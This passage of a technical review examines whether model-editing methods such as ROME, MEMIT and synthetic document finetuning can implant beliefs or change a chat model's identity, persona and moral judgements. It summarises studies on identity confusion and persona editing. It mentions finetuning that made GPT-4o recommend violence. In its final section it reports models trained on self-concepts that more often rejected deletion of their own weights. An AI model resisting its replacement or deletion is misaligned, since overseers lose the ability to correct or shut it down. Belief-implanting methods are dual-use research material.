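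The comparison is a reasonable test of whether AlphaEdit can make a model accept a complicated claim. All three methods started from the same description, and Slocum and colleagues tried variations of each and kept the best. Anyone using AlphaEdit for this purpose would also have to fit the claim into its format somehow. But the comparison can't show how deeply a model would hold a single fact that suits the method, such as the location of a tower.

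The other studies tested simple facts, with mixed results. After AlphaEdit, Llama-3 chose the new answer over the old one in most cases, but it went back to the old answer when a passage supported it. Qwen3-32B lost most of its edits while reasoning. A fairer comparison would implant the same simple facts with AlphaEdit and SDF and run all the belief-depth tests on both.

### Where synthetic documents fail

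SDF works less well for egregiously false claims. Models trained on these claims used them less in related tasks and were more likely to abandon them under scrutiny, and probes could distinguish the claims from real knowledge. One model, trained on 40,000 documents to accept an inverse cube law of gravity, used the law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it.

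The good results for the most plausible facts also call for some caution. Slocum and colleagues made false events after the knowledge cutoff by taking surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and having the documents say they hadn't happened. The unedited model already found many of these false versions likely. When asked openly about such events, the trained model also refused to answer 20% of the time and the unedited model 50%, and the scores exclude these refusals. The successes with false events before the cutoff and with subtle technical falsehoods are more demanding, because the model had learned something different.

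Slocum and colleagues describe SDF as a partial success overall. They studied isolated factual claims and left open whether SDF can implant larger systems of connected beliefs, or beliefs about what is good or right.

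## What a model's knowledge of itself is, and whether it fits the form of an edit

Every fact in the experiments so far concerned something outside the model, such as a tower, a golfer or an oven. Chat models also give their own name and maker, describe what they can do, and reply in a recognisable manner. "Self-related knowledge" is shorthand for these outputs and habits, and doesn't assume that a model has a self.

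### Four kinds of self-related knowledge

| Kind | Example | How to test it | Does it fit a triple? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The model's name is Qwen and its maker is Alibaba | Ask who it is, directly and indirectly | Yes |
| Persona | The model is patient with users | Read its replies to many unrelated requests | Only the claim to have the trait does |
| Self-description | The model can't open web pages | Ask, then compare the answer with what it can do | Partly |
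| Recognising its own text | The second message in this conversation is the model's | Ask who wrote the message | No, because the answer changes with every conversation |

A model can have one of these without another. It might describe itself as patient and still write curt replies, or name the wrong maker and still tell its own messages from the user's. A model told to play a pirate changes its manner for a while but may still name its real maker when asked.

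Identity is the part of a model's self-knowledge most like the facts in CounterFact. (Qwen, developed by, Alibaba) is an ordinary triple about a product. In the model's replies, though, the subject is usually "I", and the sentence is true only if Qwen is the speaker.

Persona fits the form of an edit worst. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that recurs across contexts and can be interpreted as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. It reviews work on persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that change a model's behavior in almost every context. Finetuning can cause such a change by accident. In the best-known case, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed anti-human opinions and recommended violence when asked about unrelated subjects.

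Beckmann and Butlin point out that a small finetuning adapter can have this effect by learning to add the same vector at every token. ROME does nearly the opposite, because it keeps the effect on ordinary text as small as possible. An editor could make the model continue "I am" with "patient", but nothing in the formula would make its other replies more patient.

An edit can make a model say that it can open web pages, but can't supply the software it needs to do so. Claims about a model's nature, such as whether it has feelings, have no agreed right answer to edit towards.

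### Models that name the wrong maker

The web text used to train models describes many chatbots. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) write in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that a model may misidentify itself as one of them unless finetuning teaches it which one it is. They call this identity confusion and distinguish six types.

| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Self-identification | GPT-4 identifies itself as GPT-3 |
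| Creation | Google's Gemini-Pro names Baidu as its creator |
| Relationship | Google's Bard describes itself as a product of Baidu |
| Reference | Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, gives a link to OpenAI's developer pages |
| Profile | A model gives a vague or wrong account of its version or purpose |
| Capabilities | A general-purpose model claims that it can make medical diagnoses |

Capabilities confusion concerns self-description, and the other types mostly concern identity. None of them covers persona or the recognition of a model's own text.

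Li and colleagues used a set of 77 questions to test 27 models, and 7 showed some form of confusion. Mistakes about the creator made up 63% of the cases. The confused models had clearly different patterns of word use, so they concluded that the cause was hallucination, not one company relabelling another's model. Their comparison doesn't rule out that a developer trained a model on text written by a competitor's model, which could pass on a name without the style.

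Those models are now old. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 newer ones with 12 prompts, most of which ask about identity indirectly. One describes a future museum exhibit about the model and asks how a sentence beginning "This creation was developed by" would continue. Another asks which organisation a film detective would accuse of making it. Each model had ten conversations per prompt, except that text-only models skipped the three prompts with images. If a model avoided the question, a second language model asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A third model compared the answers with the truth.

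The strict failure rate is the share of conversations in which the model claimed a wrong identity in the first person and without hedging. It ranged from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest and GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B near zero. Including hedged and role-played claims raised MiniMax-M2.5's rate to 96%. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The strict rate was much lower in newer versions of the same model, falling from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6.

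These failure rates were measured under pressure, and Krishna and Jain expect models to do adequately when a user simply asks who they are. Some prompts also invite a guess or a story, so a model that writes a story in which a detective accuses Google may still answer a plain question correctly. The strict rate is meant to exclude such cases, but when Krishna and Jain checked a subset of verdicts, they found that the judging model did not consistently separate direct claims from indirect ones. They collected no human annotations.

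Still, the sharp drops between versions suggest that developers can correct a model's identity, probably through further training, though Krishna and Jain didn't establish the cause. A model that names a competitor as its maker has one fact wrong about one subject, and ROME and its successors should be able to fix that kind of mistake.

### The argument from the first-person key

There is a reason to expect them to do it badly:

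1. An edit takes effect where the model computes a key similar to the subject's key.
2. It leaves other text alone only if that key is unlike the keys of other text.
3. In statements about the model, the subject is "I", "you" or a product name, and any speaker can say "I".
4. All facts about the model share that subject.
5. So an edit to one of these facts will leak into other text, conflict with other facts about the model, or miss other ways of stating the same fact.

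The conclusion allows for three kinds of failure, so almost any bad result would seem to confirm it. The argument is useful only if it predicts which failure occurs where, and that depends on how well each premise holds.

**The edit depends on the subject's key.** ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are designed this way, but RETS edits at the end of the relation. In "I was made by", the model has processed both the pronoun and the relation at "by", so a key taken there could combine them. However, RETS edits carried over to fewer paraphrases than ROME edits, and the RETS tests used facts about the outside world.

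**A clean edit needs a distinctive key**, as the formula for how much of an edit reaches other keys implies. The usual statistics understate this problem for "I" because ROME estimates them from Wikipedia, which rarely uses the first person outside quotations. Suppose one entry of the key were 1 at every "I" and 0 everywhere else, and the edit used only that entry. If one Wikipedia token in 2,000 is "I", the mean squared share of the edit that other text receives is 1/2,000, so the edit looks very clean. If one token in 40 is "I" in the model's conversations, the figure there is 1/40, fifty times as high.

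AlphaEdit could fail in the same way, because it might treat a direction that only first-person text uses as free to change. An editor could collect the statistics from conversations instead. The formula would then account for the other uses of "I", but the edit would still affect them if their keys were nearly the same as the edited one.

**Any speaker can say "I".** The main dispute is whether the key for "I" is also common to all speakers. ROME's standard procedure adds to the problem because it averages the key over random openings, in which "I" could be anyone. The procedure also assumes that the subject is a noun. It penalizes changes to what the subject is by using the prompt "Space Needle is a", which would become "I is a" unless the editor rewrote it. If "I" is the first token of the prompt, the original code also risks the collapse seen with other single-token subjects.

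A product name is a much better subject. The key for "Qwen" is probably distinctive, and "Qwen was developed by" has the same form as a CounterFact prompt. Editing that fact might also affect first-person answers. If the model answers "Who made you?" with "I am Qwen, a language model developed by", the edited subject comes shortly before the developer's name. This would be easy to test. The edit wouldn't help when the model leaves out its name, and it couldn't change the name itself.

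**All facts about the model share a subject.** With the same text before it, "I" has the same key whether the next words are "was made by" or "was trained on". Facts edited this way would interfere with one another, like the facts about John Smith in the tests of MEMIT-Merge. The editor would also have to avoid changing other sentences that begin with "I", such as those starting with "I think" or "I'm not sure".

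In a chat, however, the user's question comes before the "I". When the model starts its answer with that word, attention may already have brought in the question's topic, so the key could differ between a question about the model's maker and one about its patience. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) takes the key at an "I" that follows a personality question.

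A key that depends on the question reduces conflicts between facts, but it also makes misses more likely. An edit that activates on "I" after "Who made you?" may not activate after "Whose terms of service apply to this chat?" The ideal key would depend on the speaker and the topic but not on the wording, and the method doesn't ensure that such a key exists.

### One edit, tried in several settings

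Suppose someone tries to make Qwen name Google instead of Alibaba as its maker by applying ROME to "I was made by", with "I" as the subject. The table shows the likely results under two simple assumptions, that "I" has nearly the same key everywhere or that its key depends strongly on the speaker and context.

| Test | Right answer after the edit | If the key is the same everywhere | If the key depends on speaker and context |
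| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user asks "Who made you?" | Google | Google | Google only if the editing prompt resembled a chat |
| A clock in a story begins "I was made by" | A clockmaker | Google | A clockmaker |
| A user writes "I work for a bakery" and asks where they work | A bakery | Possibly Google | A bakery |
| "Qwen was made by" | Google | Alibaba | Alibaba |
| "Fui creado por" (Spanish for "I was created by") | Google | Probably Alibaba | Probably Alibaba |

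The first three tests involve a trade-off. If the key is the same in every context, the model answers the user's question correctly, but the edit also affects the clock and the baker. A key that depends on context avoids this, but the edit may then fail in an ordinary chat. The editor can make that failure less likely by computing the key inside the chat template, after several differently worded questions about the maker.

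The last two tests fail under either assumption. The third-person sentence needs a second edit because "Qwen" has its own key. The Spanish sentence has no separate word for "I", so the edit has no pronoun to act on. A model may represent English and Spanish similarly in its middle layers, which could help if it reached the same internal state at another token before the edited layer.

Unedited models have also given different identities in different languages. In one case that Li and colleagues collected in 2024, Bard answered in Chinese that Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had. It gave the same answer when the user repeated the question in English. This anecdote about prompting doesn't show how an edit would behave, but testing an edit in a single language isn't enough.

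The table also depends on the right answers being known. If a user asks the model to play an English teacher called Jane and then asks who made her, one developer might want "Google" and another might want an answer about her parents. The developer has to decide whether the edit should change Jane's answer.

### Whether the vector for "I" already identifies the speaker

The strongest objection to this argument is that the method uses the vector that enters an MLP several layers up, not the word "I" itself. By that point, attention has added information from the preceding text, including the markers that open the assistant's turn. If the vector encodes that the assistant is speaking, the assistant's "I" could be as distinctive as a name. Some evidence supports this objection.

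*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents different speakers. The model replied as the default assistant or as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and it also wrote stories with characters. The researchers compared these three settings at layers 9, 17 and 22 of 34, using sparse autoencoders, which break a residual-stream vector into a small number of learned directions called features. They examined the tokens between turns, the word "you" in the user's message, and the word "I" in the model's output.

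The assigned personas kept many of the assistant's features, while characters in stories had almost none. For example, a layer 22 feature that represents Gemma as a language model developed by Google was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona, but in at most 2.2% of stories. An edit attached to the assistant's "I" might therefore affect a persona such as the English teacher but not a story character such as the clock.

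Three things weaken this as evidence about keys. Danilov and colleagues pooled results from different tokens, so a feature may separate the settings at the boundary between turns but not at "I". They also removed features that were about equally common in all settings, which makes the settings look more different than they would if the full vectors were compared. Finally, they analysed the residual stream, whereas ROME uses the vector inside the MLP.

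The layer also matters, because ROME and MEMIT usually edit early or middle layers, and some of the assistant's features were still active in stories at layer 9. They practically disappeared only at layers 17 and 22. However, at least one of the layer 9 features responds to the start of a story, so its activity in stories is weak evidence about a character's "I".

When Danilov and colleagues strengthened the "developed by Google" feature at every token, the change also affected characters in stories. So this information can affect a character if it is in the residual stream, and an edit that did reach the character's "I" could well change the story.

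### The mark on a model's own messages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 open-weight models to see whether their internal states mark a message as the model's own. They placed each of 150 short, neutral descriptions in the conversation as an assistant message, a user message and a system message (the developer's instructions). The wording was the same each time, so any difference had to come from the role that the chat template assigned.

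For each layer, they measured the distances $D$ between the internal states for the assistant (A), user (U) and system (S) versions of the text, and compared them with the ratio

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

The ratio is small when the user and system versions lie close together and the assistant version lies far from both. They calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They say a layer has a self-index if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the 75 held-out test texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third has one. Of the 25 models, 13 had a self-index, and in Qwen3.8-27B all 64 layers had one.

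Li and colleagues then asked the models who had written the message. Seven models could pick out their own messages, and all seven were among the 13 with a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004.

To test for a causal link, they edited activations in six of these models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At every layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most. They then replaced an assistant message's values along these directions with those from the user version. After this edit, the models rarely claimed the message as their own, answering "you" at a rate of 0.07 or lower in every case. The reverse edit made models claim user messages, though the size of the effect varied widely. Editing along eight random directions had much less effect.

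The edits also changed how models behaved in a guessing game that includes no questions about who wrote what. In one message, the writer claims to have chosen a secret number. The model should wait for a guess if it wrote that message and make a guess if the user did. Some models couldn't play reliably even without edits. In those that could, the edits changed the model's role only in the predicted direction. Other tests showed that the edits didn't damage reading or arithmetic.

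The mark partly depends on formatting. Qwen3.8's template puts an empty reasoning block before the assistant's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues removed it and had the model answer without reasoning, the probability of "you" for its own messages dropped from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, the model still identified 63% of them as its own.

This study concerns authorship as the chat template assigns it. It doesn't test whether a model knows its name or maker, and its edits change activations while the model runs, not the weights. It still supports part of the objection. If every token of an assistant message carries a mark, the assistant's "I" probably has a different key from the user's, at least in the models with a self-index. In the other 12 models, the assistant version differed no more from the user and system versions than those two differed from each other.

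The mark can't solve the problem of the clock, though, because when the assistant writes a story, the character's "I" is also part of an assistant message. An edit would have to rely on something like the features Danilov and colleagues found to separate the two uses of "I".

### A measurement that would decide it

None of these studies measured the quantity that determines where an edit applies. To do so, a researcher would record the MLP key at "I", at each layer that an editor might use, in several settings:

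- the assistant answers differently worded questions about its maker
- the assistant answers other questions about itself
- the assistant gives advice, as in "I would start with the index"
- the user writes about themselves
- a character speaks in a story.

The researcher would take the edited key from the first setting and calculate what share of the edit each of the others receives, estimating the key statistics from conversations. A clean edit would be possible if the share were high for all the questions about the maker and low in the other four settings. A high share for advice would mean that the edit leaks into much of what the model writes, and a low share among the questions about the maker would mean that it misses rewordings.

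A low share for the story character wouldn't be enough to show that the key encodes the speaker, because unrelated text before a subject also changes its key. The researcher would need a control in which the speaker stays the same and the surrounding text changes by a similar amount. A high cosine similarity between two vectors for "I" wouldn't settle the question either, because it doesn't account for the statistics of the keys.

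Even good shares wouldn't guarantee a good edit, because a strong value can take effect at a fraction of its strength. The researcher would still have to make the edit and run the tests in the table.

### Identity carried by earlier turns

A model's answer to "who are you?" can also depend on earlier parts of the conversation. The model caches each token's attention keys and values, which are different from the MLP keys and values that ROME uses, and reuses them when processing later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin ran a preliminary experiment to test whether this cache carries a persona from one turn to the next.

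In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that gradually leads it from its usual manner towards a persona that claims to be conscious. They then shifted the stored entries for the assistant's earlier turns, at layers 32 to 47, about 15% along the "assistant axis", the direction that best separates the default assistant from characters such as ghosts and demons. They did not change the model's weights or the text of the conversation.

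All ten answers to "who are you?" described the model as a "ghost in the machine" without the change and as a "language model" with it. Beckmann and Butlin asked 12 further questions, about topics such as experience and safety, and had a language model score the answers from 0 (ordinary assistant) to 9 (conscious persona). The change lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

The experiment covers one model and one conversation, and it changes a persona and self-description rather than a name or maker. It also doesn't establish how much of an answer comes from the cache and how much from the text, since a score of 2.1 is above zero. But it shows that a model's account of itself can change while its weights and input text stay the same.

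This adds another way for a weight edit to fail. The edited model might name Google in its first reply and then, after a long role-play, give an answer that depends more on its earlier turns than on the edit. Once the model has named Google, later replies can also draw on that statement even where the edit itself wouldn't apply. A test of an edited identity therefore needs questions late in a conversation as well as at the start, including some conversations in which the model hasn't yet mentioned its maker.

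## Attempts to edit personality and self-description

Nobody appears to have published a test of ROME or MEMIT on a chat model's name or maker, so the prediction from the first-person key argument remains untested. Most published attempts concern personality. One of them, PALETTE, applies ROME and MEMIT to statements a model makes about itself.

### Twelve answers to a questionnaire

Hwang and colleagues designed PALETTE to treat a model's answer to a personality question like a fact about a subject called "I". They took the questions from an online test based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people by four pairs of opposed traits: Extraversion and Introversion, Intuition and Sensing, Thinking and Feeling, and Judging and Perceiving.

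One editing prompt contains a question about whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments are more persuasive, an instruction to answer in one sentence, and the start of an answer, "I usually feel more persuaded by". To make the model more of a Thinking type, the edit uses "I" as the subject and "factual" as the new object. r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, then changes one MLP matrix, at layer 15 in the smaller of the two models tested. Twelve such edits are meant to instil one trait and take about 27 seconds in total.

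The test measured whether the edits changed replies unrelated to the questionnaire. The edited models answered messages from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional experiences. For each reply, GPT-4o divided 100% between the two opposed traits. A Thinking score of 0.620 therefore means that GPT-4o gave Thinking 62% on average, not that it classified 62% of the replies as Thinking.

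The table shows the scores for the intended trait. "Trained" means low-rank finetuning on 10,000 to 23,000 labelled examples per pair of traits.

| Trait | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, unedited | r-ROME | MEMIT | Trained | Mistral-7B, unedited | r-ROME | MEMIT | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 0.410 | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0.706 | 0.476 | 0.485 | 0.475 | 0.604 |
| Introversion | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.573 | 0.661 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
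| Intuition | 0.420 | 0.521 | 0.443 | 0.614 | 0.245 | 0.403 | 0.355 | 0.438 |
| Sensing | 0.580 | 0.685 | 0.521 | 0.660 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| Feeling | 0.635 | 0.726 | 0.638 | 0.754 | 0.619 | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.665 |
| Thinking | 0.365 | 0.620 | 0.450 | 0.610 | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.399 | 0.439 |
| Perceiving | 0.492 | 0.547 | 0.522 | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.529 | 0.497 | 0.544 |
| Judging | 0.508 | 0.634 | 0.486 | 0.586 | 0.506 | 0.545 | 0.512 | 0.511 |

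The r-ROME edits moved all 16 scores in the intended direction. This is good evidence of a real effect because Thinking and Feeling are opposed traits. If editing had merely damaged the models and made their replies colder, the Thinking edits would have appeared to work, but the Feeling edits would have backfired.

The effect was often small, though, with an average gain of 0.115 in Qwen and 0.054 in Mistral. Thinking rose from 0.365 to 0.620 in Qwen but only from 0.381 to 0.444 in Mistral, where Extraversion barely moved, from 0.476 to 0.485. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the change in Extraversion could be chance. Training on thousands of examples raised scores by an average of 0.155 in Qwen and 0.058 in Mistral. Twelve edits therefore worked about as well as training in Mistral, though both gains were small.

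Telling the model which trait to show worked better than the edits for all eight traits in Mistral and for three of eight in Qwen. Instructing Qwen to be more of a Thinking type instead lowered the score to 0.305. Putting the twelve questions and answers in Qwen's prompt as examples raised the score only to 0.430, less than the edits did with the same material.

Hwang and colleagues also edited models for the Big Five, a set of traits more common in academic psychology. In Qwen, the edits lowered Agreeableness from 0.826 to 0.651 and raised Neuroticism from 0.230 to 0.390, and the other three traits also moved as intended. But the researchers edited each trait in only one direction, mostly towards less pleasant behaviour. A general decline in reply quality could produce some of these changes, so the results are weaker evidence than those for opposed pairs.

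Most of the benefit came from the first few edits. In Qwen, Extraversion rose to 0.514 after four edits and 0.524 after twelve, but fell to 0.475 after sixteen. The other three traits in this comparison also scored slightly lower with sixteen edits than with twelve. Interference between edits to the same subject could cause such a decline, as in the tests with facts about John Smith. But the paper doesn't report whether the models still gave the twelve edited answers at the end, so it is unclear whether later edits undid earlier ones.

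### Which "I" carries the edit

The question comes before "I" in the editing prompts, so the key may be specific to that question. If it were very specific, the edits would have little effect on a conversation about someone's day at work. The gains on EmpatheticDialogues suggest that the edits have an effect outside the questionnaire, but don't show which tokens produce it.

In the paper's example of a changed reply, a user writes about having had a good day at work and now watching TV. The unedited model responds warmly. After the Thinking edits, it calls the user's perspective interesting and asks which shows they watch, and after the Feeling edits, it opens with "Feeling great!" The user's message begins with "I", but none of the three replies, as printed, contains the word.

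If the edits caused the difference, they must have acted at the user's "I" or at tokens unrelated to the first person, and attention could then have carried the change to the reply. An effect at the user's "I" is the leak one would expect if all speakers share a key for that word, and it looks like success here because the test only scores the tone of the reply. One example can't establish this, and some variation between replies is normal. A researcher could check by rewriting the users' messages without "I", "me" or "my" and seeing how much of the gain remains.

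The settings listed for Qwen in effect replace the covariance matrix $C$ in the paper's formula with the identity matrix, which increases the average effect of an edit on other text. This is undesirable when editing facts, but it may help explain why the edits changed replies at all.

The inserted words are also hard to explain. "Factual" fits a Thinking personality, but other edits insert "taking" (as in "taking the lead") for Extraversion and "making" (as in making a to-do list) for Judging. A vector that makes the word "making" more probable has no obvious connection to an orderly character. Perhaps the search finds a vector that favours the whole option in the question, or perhaps the twelve vectors for a trait have something in common. The paper doesn't analyse the vectors. Not every edit attaches to a pronoun. One of the Feeling edits takes "facts" in the question as its subject and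 inserts "people".

Hwang and colleagues edited a model's statements about itself but measured only how it replied to other people. They didn't test whether the model described itself as a Thinking type when asked a new question, whether the change lasted through a long conversation, or whether the model still gave the right name and maker. They also didn't measure whether the edits changed how the model interpreted "I" when it referred to someone else. After the Thinking edits, for example, the model might assume that a distressed user wants an analysis, or turn every narrator in a story into an analytical person.

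### Doubtful evidence on quality and stability

The paper reports that the edited models write about as well as before and solve about as many problems on HumanEval, a programming test. But the quality tables for Qwen and Mistral are identical in all 27 cells. Two models of different sizes from different developers would not produce the same scores to two decimal places, so one table is probably a copy of the other. The results therefore cover at most one of the models, and a reader can't tell which.

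The duplication mainly undermines the claim that the Perceiving edits do similar harm in both models. The edits lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5 and the HumanEval score from 0.14 to 0.10. Hwang and colleagues cite the second table as confirmation of similar harm, but the claim has no support without separate figures for the second model. They attribute the harm to a mismatch between the Perceiving personality and the way language models learn. In another table, the scores for Introversion and Thinking are swapped. Neither mistake directly affects the main results, but both are reasons to want a replication.

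The claim that edited personalities resist contrary instructions depends on an odd measure. With $p$ for the trait's score when the prompt asks for the opposite trait, robustness is

$$R = \frac{1}{|p - 0.5|}$$

This measure gives higher values to scores near the midpoint than to scores that stay high. A model that kept a Thinking score of 0.9 when instructed to be Feeling would get 2.5, as would one that dropped to 0.1, but one that dropped to 0.51 would get 100. A high value may therefore mean only that the edit and the instruction cancelled out.

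### Why MEMIT changed less

MEMIT raised the scores by only about 0.02 on average in each model, and in Qwen it left Sensing and Judging below their unedited values. To explain this, Hwang and colleagues argue that MEMIT is good at making one fact hold consistently in many contexts, but that this rigidity is a disadvantage for personality, which people express in varied ways.

The formulas don't support this explanation. For a single edit, MEMIT only scales down ROME's change, which doesn't make the effect more rigid. The methods differ in how they combine edits, and the twelve edits here had very similar subjects.

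Suppose all twelve prompts gave the same key. MEMIT would solve for the edits together and write roughly their average. ROME makes the edits one at a time, and each search starts from output that earlier edits have already changed. If the twelve changes shared a component that made replies more analytical, the average would contain it once, but successive ROME edits could add it several times. ROME could therefore have the larger effect without generalising any better, although real keys for "I" vary with the question, so neither method would behave exactly like this.

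The covariance matrix may also matter. MEMIT's formula always includes it, but the r-ROME edits to Qwen apparently did not use it, so r-ROME may have changed the output at many more tokens. This is hard to judge because the paper lists no settings for MEMIT.

If the explanation based on generalisation is right, MEMIT should make the model give the twelve edited answers but fail to change its other replies. If MEMIT had already failed on the twelve answers, the problem would be in writing the edits, not in the nature of personality. It would be easy to check those answers and to test both methods with the same covariance setting and the same size of change.

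### Personality methods that don't use ROME

Other studies with "editing" in their titles didn't test rank-one or mass methods, so they provide little evidence about them. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PersonalityEdit, a benchmark of 2,000 topics with opinions written to show Extraversion, Agreeableness or Neuroticism. An edit might make a model sound anxious when asked about the band Coldplay without changing its opinions on other topics. Such an edit is closer to changing a fact about Coldplay than to changing a persona, which would show in replies on any topic.

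They compared MEND, two methods that leave the original weights unchanged, and a plain instruction. The results on GPT-J and the Llama-2 chat models were mostly poor. Scores based on probabilities can also be misleading. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, MEND scored slightly higher than IKE, a method that puts examples in the prompt, when the measure was how probable the model found prepared text (48.61 against 45.75). But when the models wrote their own text, a classifier found the intended trait in 72.0% of IKE's outputs and only 29.8% of MEND's, even after incoherent outputs were removed. Guessing among the three traits would give about 33%.

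Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, used the same benchmark but changed the model's internal vectors while it was writing. They trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell which of three personalities the model was about to show. At every new token, they then pushed each layer's vector $R$ across the classifier's boundary towards the target:

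$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(\hat{p}) - b - w^\top R}{\|w\|^2}\; w$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias for the target trait, and $\hat{p}$ is the probability the classifier should assign to that trait after the edit. From the middle layers on, the classifiers separated the three personalities almost perfectly. But the prompts specified which personality the model should adopt, so the classifiers may partly have detected the instruction.

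The test was demanding because the prompt specified one personality and the edit targeted another. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method succeeded 44.3% of the time on average, compared with 32.7% for IKE and 30.3% for MEND. The method succeeded only 3.1% of the time for changes from Neuroticism to Agreeableness.

MEND's average isn't evidence of partial success. In Llama-2, MEND scored 97% and 94% on the two changes to Extraversion and zero on the other four. When GPT-4 rated the same outputs, its ratings moved slightly away from the target traits, so the classifier that produced the scores had apparently labelled nearly everything extraverted.

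*DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the weights unchanged. It addresses a weakness of NPTI, an earlier method that alters roughly 20,000 neurons (the units in the middle of the MLP blocks) for each trait. In Llama-3 8B, NPTI lowered accuracy on school-level mathematics problems, originally 75.4%, by 5 to 66 percentage points, depending on the trait. DPN-LE compares average activations in 1,000 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair showing a high level of the trait and the other a low level. It then changes only the neurons whose activations differ by a large and consistent amount, about 700 per trait.

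The selection reduced the average loss in mathematics from 16.0 to 10.3 points when the method strengthened a trait, and from 40.8 to 5.1 when it weakened one. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, DPN-LE reduced performance slightly more than NPTI did. A carefully written prompt scored higher than DPN-LE on both the trait (9.35 against 9.11 out of 10) and fluency (9.90 against 9.08).

What makes DPN-LE relevant to ROME is the place where it acts. It changes the vector that enters the MLP's second matrix, which is the vector that ROME calls the key. Let $s$ contain the difference for each selected neuron and zeros elsewhere, and let $\gamma$ set the strength. For any key $k$, the output becomes

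$$W(k + \gamma s) = Wk + \gamma Ws$$

The added term doesn't depend on $k$, so DPN-LE adds the same vector to the layer's output whatever the text is about. This suits a personality better than ROME's edit, which depends on the subject's key.

### Moral judgements attached to an action

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests ROME on moral judgements instead of personality. Its benchmark items use an action where a factual edit would have a subject. For example, one edit changes "Cheating on an exam demonstrates dishonesty" to "Cheating on an exam demonstrates creativity". The benchmark has about 1,200 such items, written with help from language models and covering four ethical theories.

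The main experiment edited GPT-2 XL and tested rewordings of the verb separately from rewordings of the action. For an edit about cheating, "cheating exemplifies" changes only the verb, and "committing academic dishonesty" changes the action. SERAC sends relevant prompts to a separate small model, and IKE again puts examples in the prompt. Scores from 0 to 1 show how often each method produced the new judgement.

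| Prompt | Finetuning of one layer | Low-rank adaptation | ROME | SERAC | IKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As edited | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb reworded | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Action reworded | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Ripa and Davies attribute ROME's drop to rewording that removes the subject, the phrase used to compute the edit. ROME fails in the same way when a subject is renamed, as with the Republic of Slovenia, but the failure is more severe for actions because people can describe cheating in many more ways than they can name a city. Personality traits can also be described in many ways, so edits to them have the same problem.

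They also suggest that low-rank adaptation did better because models store moral reasoning in a more distributed way than facts, but the result could have a different cause. ROME ties the change to a key, so it would lose much of its effect on a reworded action however the model stored the judgement. To support the claim about storage, they would need to run the same comparison on ordinary facts whose subjects are equally easy to rephrase.

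The adapter may have succeeded partly by spreading the new judgement too widely. All methods scored nearly perfectly on leaving similar actions alone, but the test measures the absolute change in a word's probability, which can be small even when the relative change is large. A tenfold rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, for example, is a change of 0.0009, which is the adapter's average. Ripa and Davies acknowledge that their test of side effects is limited. They also tested only judgements, so a model that calls cheating creative might still refuse to help anyone cheat.

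### Training a model on what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho studied whether changing a model's statements about itself changes its other choices. They trained models on different accounts of what "I" means for a language model: its weights, the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. For each account, they wrote 1,200 short dialogues in which the model answers questions about its identity. In the weights version, "I" refers to one particular set of parameters, and the model ends when no copy of them exists.

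They filtered out dialogues that stated or implied a wish, intention or value judgement. They then trained five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-31B, on each version with rank-16 adapters for only 150 steps per model.

In one test, the model decided whether to approve an operation that would end one of these things, such as deleting every copy of its current parameters. In another, it chose which three things to carry over to a new deployment. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the trained models protected what they had learned to call "I" than the untrained models did.

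| "I" refers to | Rejects the operation that ends it | Ranks it first to carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | +45 | +74 |
| Running process | +52 | +45 |
| Model family | +27 | +55 |
| Goal | +8 | +46 |
| Preferences | +24 | +4 |

A running process can't move to a new deployment, so the second column uses its stored conversation history instead. For the family, it uses the archive of earlier versions.

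The models didn't become more protective in general, since 14 of the 20 average rejection rates fell for things other than their own "I". Their choices also followed details of the definitions. Models trained to identify with their weights approved their own replacement by an exact copy 74% of the time, but by an unrelated model only 18% of the time. An exact copy has the same weights, so it counts as the same model under the definition they had learned.

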